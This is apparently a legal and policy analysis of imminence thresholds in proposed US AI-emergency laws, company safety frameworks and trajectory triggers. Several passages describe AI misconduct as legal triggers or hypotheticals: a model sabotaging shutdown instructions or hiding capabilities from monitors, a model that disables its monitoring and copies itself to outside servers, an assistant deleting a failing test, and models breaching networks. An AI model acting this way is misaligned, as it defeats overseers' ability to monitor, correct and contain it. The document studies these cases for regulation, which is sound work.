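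The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". Before they could be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts, use the challenged law instead of another, obtain a special court's approval and succeed in intercepting a conversation that included them. The Court was unwilling to guess what so many independent decision-makers would do.

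A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court was more generous. An anti-abortion group had accused an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and he had complained to a state commission under a law against false campaign statements. He dropped the complaint after losing his seat, but the group wanted to make similar accusations in later elections. The Court unanimously let the group challenge the law, saying that a future injury is enough if it is "certainly impending" *or* there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur.

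A developer might cite *Clapper* to argue that "impending" means nearly certain. The argument is weak because the Court wrote "certainly impending", and it would not have needed "certainly" if "impending" already meant that. Also, the injury must be impending in standing cases, whereas the risk must be impending under the FRONTIER Act. An official can be sure that a risk is coming while thinking the injury unlikely. For example, an expert might be certain that a model will be able to help poisoners by March and still put the chance of a mass poisoning at 5%.

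The reasoning in *Clapper* about chains of events would help the developer more. Warnings about a superhuman AI researcher also depend on decisions that other people have not yet made, and a judge who remembered the case might doubt that the outcome was foreseeable. The government could reply that standing rules exist partly to keep judges out of the other branches' work. They limit who may sue, and do not suggest that an agency should ignore a danger until it is certain.

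### From a provisional order to a judge

Under Section 8 of the bill, the Secretary must start with a *provisional order*, which requires only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the developer receives it. If the developer receives the order on March 1, it has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer waits until the last day, the decision is due by April 10 and the provisional order expires on April 15, after 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing on March 1, it could have its decision by March 31, and the order would then expire a week after that decision.

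To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a *final order* before the provisional one expires. This requires a written finding that the risk is imminent, with the factual basis for that finding. A second provisional order on the same activity needs materially different facts, so a Secretary who misses the deadline can't simply issue another. A new measurement of faster progress might qualify, but redating an old measurement should not.

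A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it any number of times. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time, which is a useful check on forecasts. If the Secretary predicted in April that a dangerous capability was weeks away and it had not appeared by July, the developer would have a good argument against renewal. But if the order had stopped the training, the capability could not have appeared, so the prediction would be untested. The Secretary would then need other evidence, such as the progress of similar models at other companies.

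The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent or the developer has met the order's conditions. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this as the burden of justifying the order, but the bill's standard is probably less demanding than that suggests. Federal contracting rules also use "adequate evidence" as the standard for suspending a contractor suspected of wrongdoing, and in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972) the D.C. Circuit likened it to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If courts applied that meaning here, the Secretary would need more than a suspicion but much less than proof that a disaster was likely. But the contracting rule concerns past events,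 and the bill does not explain what makes evidence of a future event adequate.

The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order. METR's redactions would cause less trouble here than in an ordinary lawsuit, since Anthropic already has its own data and the bill would give the Commerce Department access to unredacted assessments of the largest developers. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them before making a final finding. By publishing such methods, it could settle in advance how officials should measure acceleration and how much weight to give it.

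Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of work to an order based on a misreading of "impending". The sponsors evidently thought that a short order could do only limited damage. That is reasonable for most products, but 45 days is a long time in a close race between AI companies, and it might be long enough for an official who wanted to punish one of them.

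After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge may suspend the order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is a stricter test than the likely success that *Winter* requires. The judge must also enforce a valid order without any showing of irreparable harm, which *Winter* would otherwise require of the government. Violations could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

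An order covers modified versions of the named model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal workings. This largely addresses the risk that an order against one model may be obsolete within months. But AI speeds up AI research by writing code and designing experiments, and a model can help build its successor this way without supplying any of the training data. The order might not cover that successor. The Secretary could amend the order to add the new model, but would still have to show that it posed a risk of its own.

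### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion are the same as in the House bill, but the procedure is very different.

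| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| How the judge treats the department's view | Upholds a final order unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" |
| Weapons on the list | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological, with cyberattacks listed separately |
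| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the department | Register with the department and certify themselves |

Both texts use the word "imminent", but the requirement would be much harder to satisfy under Anthropic's draft. A judge applying the House bill would ask whether the Secretary's prediction was reasonable, while the draft would require the judge to be personally persuaded, probably after hearing the company's experts argue the opposite. An official with a trend-based warning would also lose the deference that courts usually give an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. If Congress left "imminent" undefined, a judge might begin with a dictionary, as the Supreme Court did in *Meghrig*.

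The outside evaluators would not make up for this. They would have to tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the department would then have to make a detailed case in court, separate from anything the evaluator had said, and that the judge would owe no deference to the evaluators either.

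In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a less demanding test. It would let the government stop or discourage the release of any model that posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and the sentence proposing this power did not mention imminence. The paper also warned against overly broad regulatory power and promised safeguards against misuse. An imminence requirement could be one of those safeguards, but it would exclude some significant risks. A model that will probably cause a disaster in five years poses a significant risk, but a judge might well decide that the risk is not imminent.

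The company also seems to have narrowed the list of dangers. In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed that developers test their models for four categories of risk, including AI-accelerated development, and publish a summary of the results. According to Politico, the October draft lists only three risks that could justify blocking a model: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's controls. Hashim, however, praises the draft for including ways to handle the risks of automated AI research. Both accounts could be right if the draft covers automated research in its testing or reporting duties but not in its blocking power, in which case evidence like METR's could lead to a report but could not justify blocking a model.

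Several critics thought the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that a judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public would suffer without one. This seems the most serious objection, because a judge who weighs only the harm an order would do will see a reason to refuse it in every case. Even for an ordinary injunction, judges must weigh the harm on both sides.

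Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI and law, expects evaluators without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, few evaluators would be keen to report an imminent risk to the government. Hashim also criticises the draft for not letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be fully capable of improving itself in 2027. A statute that only Congress can update is poorly suited to a technology that might change so much in a year.

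Both bills would override some state laws on advanced AI, which makes the federal imminence test more important. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Neither level of government could then suspend a model over a danger that was grave but not imminent. This fits poorly with the company's June framework, under which judges would read any limits on state power narrowly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the states.

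Anthropic first defended the draft, with a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, were too new to include.

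Mowshowitz was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, even if it might prefer something else. Cimino's explanation is plausible, since nobody has much experience of turning the speed of AI progress into a legal rule. But a company that doubts whether the law can deal with speed yet could have written the bill to let a regulator address it later.

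A better defence of going to court first is that an official who can stop a company's main product overnight can also use that power to extract favours or punish critics, and a judge is harder to pressure than a member of the cabinet. Congress could keep this protection without making the government wait for a full trial by letting the department issue a short-term order and requiring it to persuade a judge within, say, ten days. The judge could decide the meaning of "imminent" independently while giving weight to the department's technical predictions.

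### An order that follows an incident

Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, left the word "imminent" out of the emergency power in his *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so immediacy affects what the Secretary may order but not whether the power exists.

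This is a state threshold, meaning that it is triggered by something that already exists or has happened. One type of covered incident is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other types require no injury. An incident is also covered if the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability, intention or action from the mechanism that monitors it, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

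These triggers address a criticism of the other House bill, the FRONTIER Act. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* observes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers would have to report under that bill involve no harm, yet the government could act only on large events. Under Lieu's bill, a harmless incident could justify an order by itself. The Secretary would have to prove only that the incident happened, which is usually much easier than proving what a future model will do.

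The definition of lost control may be too broad, though. Suppose an AI assistant assigned to fix a bug deletes the test that detects it. The developer did not intend that goal, so the incident qualifies, although no sensible official would shut down the system over it. The proportionality rule would limit the response, but a company would have to trust the Secretary to apply it. Companies would also have to report every such incident within 15 days, and the serious ones could be overlooked among thousands of trivial ones.

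Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. This exemption is sensible, since such tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour in a safe place. But the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and a system may break out of one. If a model that was supposed to attack a simulated network attacked a real company's network instead, the developer would say the incident happened during a test, and the government would say the test ended when the model escaped. The issue matters in practice. CFO Dive reported in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed cybersecurity breaches caused by some of its models, shortly after OpenAI made a similar disclosure, and that Trahan was calling for hearings.

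A trend-based warning could not trigger Lieu's emergency power, because faster progress is not an incident. The bill gives forecasts a smaller role in another provision. When making rules about shutdown capabilities, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be ready with gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities, if there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Evidence of acceleration could help show that companies should prepare these measures early.

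The bill may also fail to cover the systems that matter most for AI R&D acceleration. It covers companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model that Anthropic used only for its own research would earn nothing directly, so the law might not apply to it. A newly released model would also have no revenue from the previous year, unless a court treated all of a company's models as one technology. The Secretary must update these definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and could try to include such models, but a court might question whether Congress had allowed a rule to remove the revenue requirement.

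An affected company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Under these deadlines, a company would reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and the judge could review whether an incident occurred without evaluating a forecast.

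### The Senate draft and the end of the session

In the Senate, meanwhile, the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were drafting a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September 2026, Semafor reported that their draft was the only viable option before 2027. The senators had not published the text, so outsiders could not tell whether it contained an imminence clause. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to those threats would leave out cyberattacks, loss of control and the speed of AI research. Klobuchar spoke more generally of the risks posed by AI systems, so the final scope may have been unsettled.

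The House referred both of its bills to committee in July, and in October Stanciuc still described the FRONTIER Act as the main AI safety bill before Congress. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could then change the definitions and reconsider the limits on state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework so far but thought that its sweeping effect on state laws made it worse than nothing.

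### Export controls, which need no imminence

In June 2026, the government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models without having to satisfy any imminence test. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive goods, software or technology if national security or foreign policy justifies it. Giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Act exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

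The episode supports two opposite arguments. People who fear abuse of power see it as a reason to require imminence and an independent judge. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its October draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic had another reason for concern because it was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

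To people who fear dangerous models, the same episode shows that the government can already act quickly, and that a new law with a strict test might take this ability away. That depends on the clauses that make the new procedure exclusive. Anthropic's draft would bar every agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and the department would need a court's permission. The company could argue that an export control that effectively shut down a model amounted to a suspension.

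The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exclusivity clause. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model *on the ground that* it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping American technology from a rival, could still use export controls. Oddly, the government would face the most procedure when it claimed that the danger was closest. An official with only a trend-based warning might prefer to say that the danger was not yet imminent and look for authority in another law. A court could treat that explanation as a pretext if internal documents showed that officials had feared an imminent disaster, but the developer would first have to obtain the documents.

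## One AI warning put through every test

An official choosing among these laws can compare them by applying each to the same evidence. Suppose the official's file holds the public evidence of late November 2026 on the speed of AI progress. It includes METR's estimate for Anthropic, Kinniment and colleagues' finding that public models are improving rapidly, and the AI Futures Project's forecast. It also includes DeepMind's steady index and Epoch's failed research agents, because any company's lawyers would add them.

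The file leaves out incidents so that readers can tell how much the trend contributes by itself. Some incidents have occurred. METR, for example, has published a brief investigation of how AI agents behaved in what it calls the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident.

### What the trend alone can justify

The environmental statutes don't cover AI, and none of the three AI texts is law. The table therefore assumes that Congress has copied the environmental wording into an AI statute and has passed each AI text unchanged.

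| Test | Requirement | Evidence in the file | Missing | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste law | A reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat | Faster progress, probably helped by AI | A route from speed to injury | Perhaps a compulsory study, but no shutdown |
| Pesticide law | Serious harm substantially likely during the hearing | A forecast covering that period | A hazardous product and data on its effects | No suspension |
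| Preliminary injunction | Irreparable harm likely before judgment | Faster progress | A planned act that nobody could undo | Refused |
| Suspension of rights under a treaty | An actual or imminent threat to the life of the nation | METR's rating of present catastrophic risk as low | A danger that could strike now | Unlawful |
| American emergency law (IEEPA) | An unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Acceleration at an American company | A foreign source | No power to halt Anthropic's research |
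| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril, with no other way to avert it | A forecast with dates | Near-certainty, and proof that milder steps would fail | Fails |
| Self-defence | An armed attack, or on the wider reading an imminent one | A capability that may be coming | An attacker | Fails |
| *Brandenburg* | Speech meant and likely to produce imminent lawbreaking | None | A speaker urging a crime | Does not apply |
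| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of a listed kind | Faster progress | A named model and a listed danger | No order |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge persuaded of a foreseeable and imminent risk | Faster progress | The same, plus evidence the judge can examine | Refused |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | None | An incident | No order |

In most of these cases the company's strongest evidence would be METR's agreement that the catastrophic risk was low. The official could answer that METR was rating models as they stood on July 15. By late November that rating was more than four months old, and by METR's main estimate, progress in that time would have taken about eight months at the earlier pace. That would make the rating outdated, but it wouldn't show that the risk had become high.

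The file is more useful for obtaining better evidence. METR's assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which an agency with subpoena power could use to decide what to demand.

### Adding a dangerous capability, then an escape

Suppose that in January 2027 government testers give a harmless task that resembles making a dangerous virus to two groups of people without laboratory training. The group with only internet search fails, while most of the group using a company's new model succeeds. The company plans to publish the model's weights in 60 days.

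Suppose instead that the original file also describes an incident in February. A model doing research inside the company disables its monitoring software and copies itself to rented servers. Engineers delete the copies two days later, and nobody is hurt.

| Test | Trend alone | With the virus result | With the escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste-law wording | A study at most | An order against publishing the weights | An investigation |
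| Pesticide-law wording | No | Suspension likely | Only if a harmful repeat is likely during the hearing |
| Preliminary injunction | No | Likely | Only with proof that a harmful repeat is likely |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Only if another escape could cause mass casualties or huge losses |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Probably | Possible, but harder to prove |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | Yes, if the Act covers the system |
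| Treaty suspension, necessity, self-defence | No | No | No, because engineers contained it |

The virus result involves a product, a route to injury and an irreversible act with a date, all of which the trend lacked. It also fits the FRONTIER Act's category of weapons help that is not publicly available. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary could limit an order to some uses or make it depend on specified safeguards, rather than stop all work on the model. An order could forbid publication and leave the model running inside the company. Lieu's Kill Switch bill would still apply only if the model had hidden the skill from its monitors.

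Acceleration might then help the company. If rivals will publish equally capable models in four months, the company's lawyers can argue that blocking this one achieves little. The government would have to explain what it could do with those four months, such as requiring laboratories that sell DNA to screen their orders.

The escape clearly counts as a covered incident under Lieu's bill, although the bill may not apply to a model that earns no revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a reportable loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose writer is not a lawyer, reads that category as including any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The Act's text gives this reading some support, since it exempts designed tests from the category for deception but not from the one for loss of control. To go beyond reporting and issue an order, the Secretary would have to show what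 another escaped copy could do, which would be much easier if the model had also passed the virus test.

A company that has repaired the fault could cite *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police officers had choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, but the Supreme Court refused him an injunction against chokeholds because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. The trend helps the government here, because a repair that works on one model may fail on a more capable successor, which may arrive within months.

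The international tests could become relevant if the copies survived. For example, if the copies were attacking hospitals from servers in a country that refused to delete them, another government could argue that necessity excused wiping the servers remotely. *Brandenburg* would still not apply, because no one had urged a crime.

### How the length of the window changes the forecast

Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than their superhuman AI researcher. This section uses the midpoint, 50%, as a working figure. Their forecast came out on November 10, 2026, 417 days before the start of 2028.

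If the milestone's chance of arriving is the same every day, it must be about 0.17% a day, because a 99.83% daily chance of no arrival gives about a 50% chance of no arrival over 417 days. The chance of arrival within *t* days is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/417).

| Window | Legal source of the window | Constant daily chance | Rising daily chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Longest life of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act | 7% | 1% |
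| 4 months | A pesticide suspension hearing | 18% | 6% |
| 18 months | EPA's assumed minimum for a pesticide cancellation hearing | 60% | 70% |
| 2 years | The upper end of "the year or two" in the aldrin case | 70% | 88% |

The last column assumes that the daily chance starts at zero and rises in a straight line, with the total chance by the end of 2027 still at 50%. This assumption is more realistic for the early weeks. The forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before it outdoes experts at nearly everything, so a 7% chance of the later milestone by Christmas Day 2026 is too high.

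A company's lawyer could truthfully tell a judge that the milestone is very unlikely within 45 days, and the government's lawyer could truthfully reply that it is likely within two years. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify which period matters. Its 45-day limit applies to how long a provisional order lasts, not to how far ahead the Secretary may look.

None of these percentages is a chance of harm, because an AI system could outperform every expert without injuring anyone. If we assume, purely for illustration, that reaching the milestone has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and that the daily chance of reaching it is constant, then the probability that the milestone arrives within the window and eventually causes a catastrophe is 0.7% for 45 days and 7% for two years. The chance of catastrophe *within* the window is lower still, because the harm may come long after the milestone.

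People disagree enormously about the assumed 10%. Mowshowitz thinks such rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, which implies a figure above 50% and would raise the results to at least 3.6% and 35%. A sceptic who assumed 0.1% would get 0.007% and 0.07%. Replacing the sceptic's assumption with Mowshowitz's multiplies the result by at least 500, while extending the period from 45 days to two years multiplies it by about ten. Lawyers who argue only about the arrival date are therefore neglecting the assumption that affects the result most. In its 2025 pilot, METR asked forecasters about effects on society as well as speed, and a larger survey of that kind would at least give a court a sourced figure.

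### How long the remedies take

Estimates of how long federal agencies take to make rules depend on which rules are counted. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication. About 46% of the rules took less than a year, and about 11% took more than five years.

Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 41% longer than average. Those that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before proposing a rule, took 4.4 years on average. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cautions that the advance notice may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for complicated or contentious rules. A rule limiting AI research would be both, so 401 days is probably optimistic.

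Agencies can skip the usual proposal and comment period if they find "good cause", such as an emergency. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Outside the pandemic years, they issued two to ten such rules a year. GAO did not assess whether the agencies' reasons were good.

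A preliminary injunction can be much faster. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* reports that Anthropic sued over its blacklisting on March 9, 2026 and won an injunction 17 days later, on March 26. The judge, Lin (2026), put the order on hold for seven more days. One case can't show how long injunctions usually take, and this one was brought by a company against the government. An agency that had to prove a forecast might need more time.

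In the same case, the U.S. District Court (2026) found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's due process rights by giving it no notice or chance to respond. Officials who skip notice to save time risk a similar finding.

An emergency order can take effect on the day the company receives it, but the decision to issue one may take years, as it did with DCPA. The next table starts each period on November 10, 2026 and uses the constant daily chance.

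| Remedy | Time taken | Chance that the milestone arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's injunction, including the seven-day hold | 24 days | 4% |
| First rules under the FRONTIER Act, if Congress had enacted it that day | 180 days | 26% |
| Median federal rule, from initial notice | 401 days | 49% |
| EPA's order on DCPA, from the decisive study | About 2 years | 70% |
| Significant rule from EPA's air office | 2.5 years | 78% |
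| Economically significant rule with an advance notice | 4.4 years | 93% |

Under the last-opportunity reading, these response times largely determine whether the danger is imminent. Suppose a remedy must be in force by the end of 2027. An agency that takes the median time would have to propose its rule by November 26, 2026. Major rules normally wait another 60 days before taking effect, which moves the deadline to September 27, 2026, before METR published its assessment. If officials need 30 days to prepare an emergency order, they could wait until December 2, 2027 to start.

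On these figures, being too late for a rule doesn't justify an emergency order now, because an official could still issue the order a year later. The missed deadline is a reason to start the rule at once and perhaps to look for good cause to shorten the rulemaking.

But waiting until December 2027 means accepting a 50% chance of being too late. If the official will accept only a 10% chance, the order must be in force by January 12, 2027, and preparation must start by December 13, 2026. If the daily chance rises over time, the order could wait until late April. A legislature that adopts the last-opportunity reading should therefore specify how large a chance of being late the government has to accept, because otherwise each official can choose the date by choosing the percentage.

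### Common errors

Lawyers and officials on both sides can misuse a file like this one in several ways:

- They may treat a forecast date as a harm date. A 50% chance of a milestone before 2028 doesn't mean that a disaster is due in 2028, or that everyone is safe until then. A less capable model could do serious damage earlier.
- They may let gravity stand in for proof. Even under a test like *Ethyl*'s, the official still has to show some probability. The possibility of extinction is not evidence that a particular model could cause it.
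- They may use the test for the wrong action. A company might cite the *Caroline* formula against a duty to report test results, or a government might cite the mercury case to defend a shutdown, although the court there ordered only a study.
- They may count the same evidence twice. The AI Futures forecast draws heavily on METR's assessment, so the two are not independent.
- They may read a failed test as a finding of safety. If the Secretary can't issue an order under Lieu's bill, that means only that no covered incident has occurred.

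## Thresholds set on the direction and speed of progress

A trend alone fails most of these tests, but a legislature could set a *trajectory threshold*, a legal trigger based on the rate or projected course of progress. To meet it, officials would only have to prove the trend. The threshold could replace imminence in a new law, or it could give officials mild powers early while the law still requires imminence for harsh ones.

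### Three ways to write the trigger

Suppose a government uses an index like Epoch's, on which the best model scores 174 and the top score usually rises 14 points a year. Suppose also that experts agree a model scoring 200 could help an amateur design a pandemic virus, and that the government needs 18 months to put defences in place. The score of 200 and the 18 months are invented.

A *rate* trigger applies when progress reaches a set multiple of its usual speed, such as 28 points a year. It can be set without knowing that 200 is the dangerous score, which is useful when experts disagree about which score is dangerous. But it would also trip if no score were dangerous.

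A *projected-time* trigger applies when a named capability is likely to arrive sooner than the government can respond. At 14 points a year, a model will score 200 in about 22 months, so a government that needs 18 months to prepare its defences can still wait. If the pace doubles, the time left falls to 11 months and the trigger applies, but the defences will be seven months late. Officials should therefore project from the fastest pace that is reasonably likely, even if the latest measurements show slower progress. This trigger writes the last-opportunity reading into the statute and answers Lubell's objection to it, because the legislature has named the event to prevent. But it depends on forecasts, and AI forecasters have a mixed record.

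An *early capability level* applies when a model reaches a score some distance below the dangerous one. This is a state threshold, since the model already exists, so it is the easiest of the three to prove in court. The trend matters only for deciding how far below the dangerous score to set it. If responding takes 18 months and scores rise 14 points a year, the margin should be 21 points, which puts the threshold at 179. If scores rise twice as fast, the margin should be 42 points and the threshold 158, which today's best model has already far exceeded. A drafter could avoid this problem by stating the margin in months and having an agency convert it into points each year.

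Some rules already use versions of these triggers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define risk tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that this gives authorities time to plan. It also describes a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that uses early capability levels. Models that approach a "yellow line" need stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on development or release.

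*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction would be unenforceable until too late, so the law should prohibit specific earlier capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself without help. It compares these to the quantities that nuclear inspectors watch for, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The comparison is useful, but it makes AI thresholds seem better grounded than they are, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs and nobody knows which benchmark score makes a model dangerous.

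### Anthropic's threshold

The best-developed thresholds on the direction and speed of progress are in AI companies' voluntary safety policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic first published in 2023, and these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company's own definition may therefore end up in a statute.

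Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several elements:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
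- That rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds because yearly gains multiply. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The policy also says that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, for much the same reason that Cotra's calculation required far more than twice the labour.

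Anthropic has had trouble with this definition and concedes in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the October 2024 version, under which the threshold was met if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate between 2018 and early 2024. Officials could have checked that against a fixed historical figure. The current version compares progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the wording again to exclude a case in which AI helps enormously but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. A legislature that copied the definition into a statute could expect the same trouble and would be slower to fix it, so it should let an agency update the details by regulation.

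In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic applied the test to itself while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus. The October 26 version warned that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On November 2, the company admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it announced in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

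Without the words "or expect", the threshold might not have been met yet. Benchmark scores measure research that is already finished, so a company that relies on them will recognise an acceleration late. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold was a close question even for experts with access to the data. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

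An official should also consider why the company made the announcement. Investors can sue over material risks that a prospectus leaves out, so the company has a reason to disclose early, and reporting fast progress may also attract buyers. The filing is still a formal statement by the company that knows most about the subject, and a regulator could reasonably ask to see the forecasts behind it.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under the policy, Anthropic plans "moonshot" security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, risk reports with outside review, and comprehensive logs of critical AI development that AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. It promises to delay development as needed in two situations. In the first, it is clearly ahead of competitors that will not soon have a similarly capable model, and it cannot yet make a strong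 argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors can make such an argument and its own safety measures fall short of theirs. It won't commit to more on its own because less careful companies might then set the pace.

### The equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) attaches a much stronger consequence to a much higher speed. AI self-improvement reaches its "critical" level on either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Much progress would occur during the months needed to meet the lagging indicator, since three months at five times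 the 2024 pace equals fifteen months at the 2024 pace.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a level at which AI has substantially accelerated AI development or could do so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. DeepMind also runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold is set below the dangerous level, by a margin that depends on how often the company tests.

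If all three companies tripled their speed of progress, Anthropic and DeepMind would probably have crossed their thresholds and OpenAI would not have crossed its critical threshold. They also use different baselines and promise different responses. A statute could impose one definition on all three, which may be the strongest argument for legislating even if Congress mostly copied what companies already do.

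### What banks and epidemics offer as models

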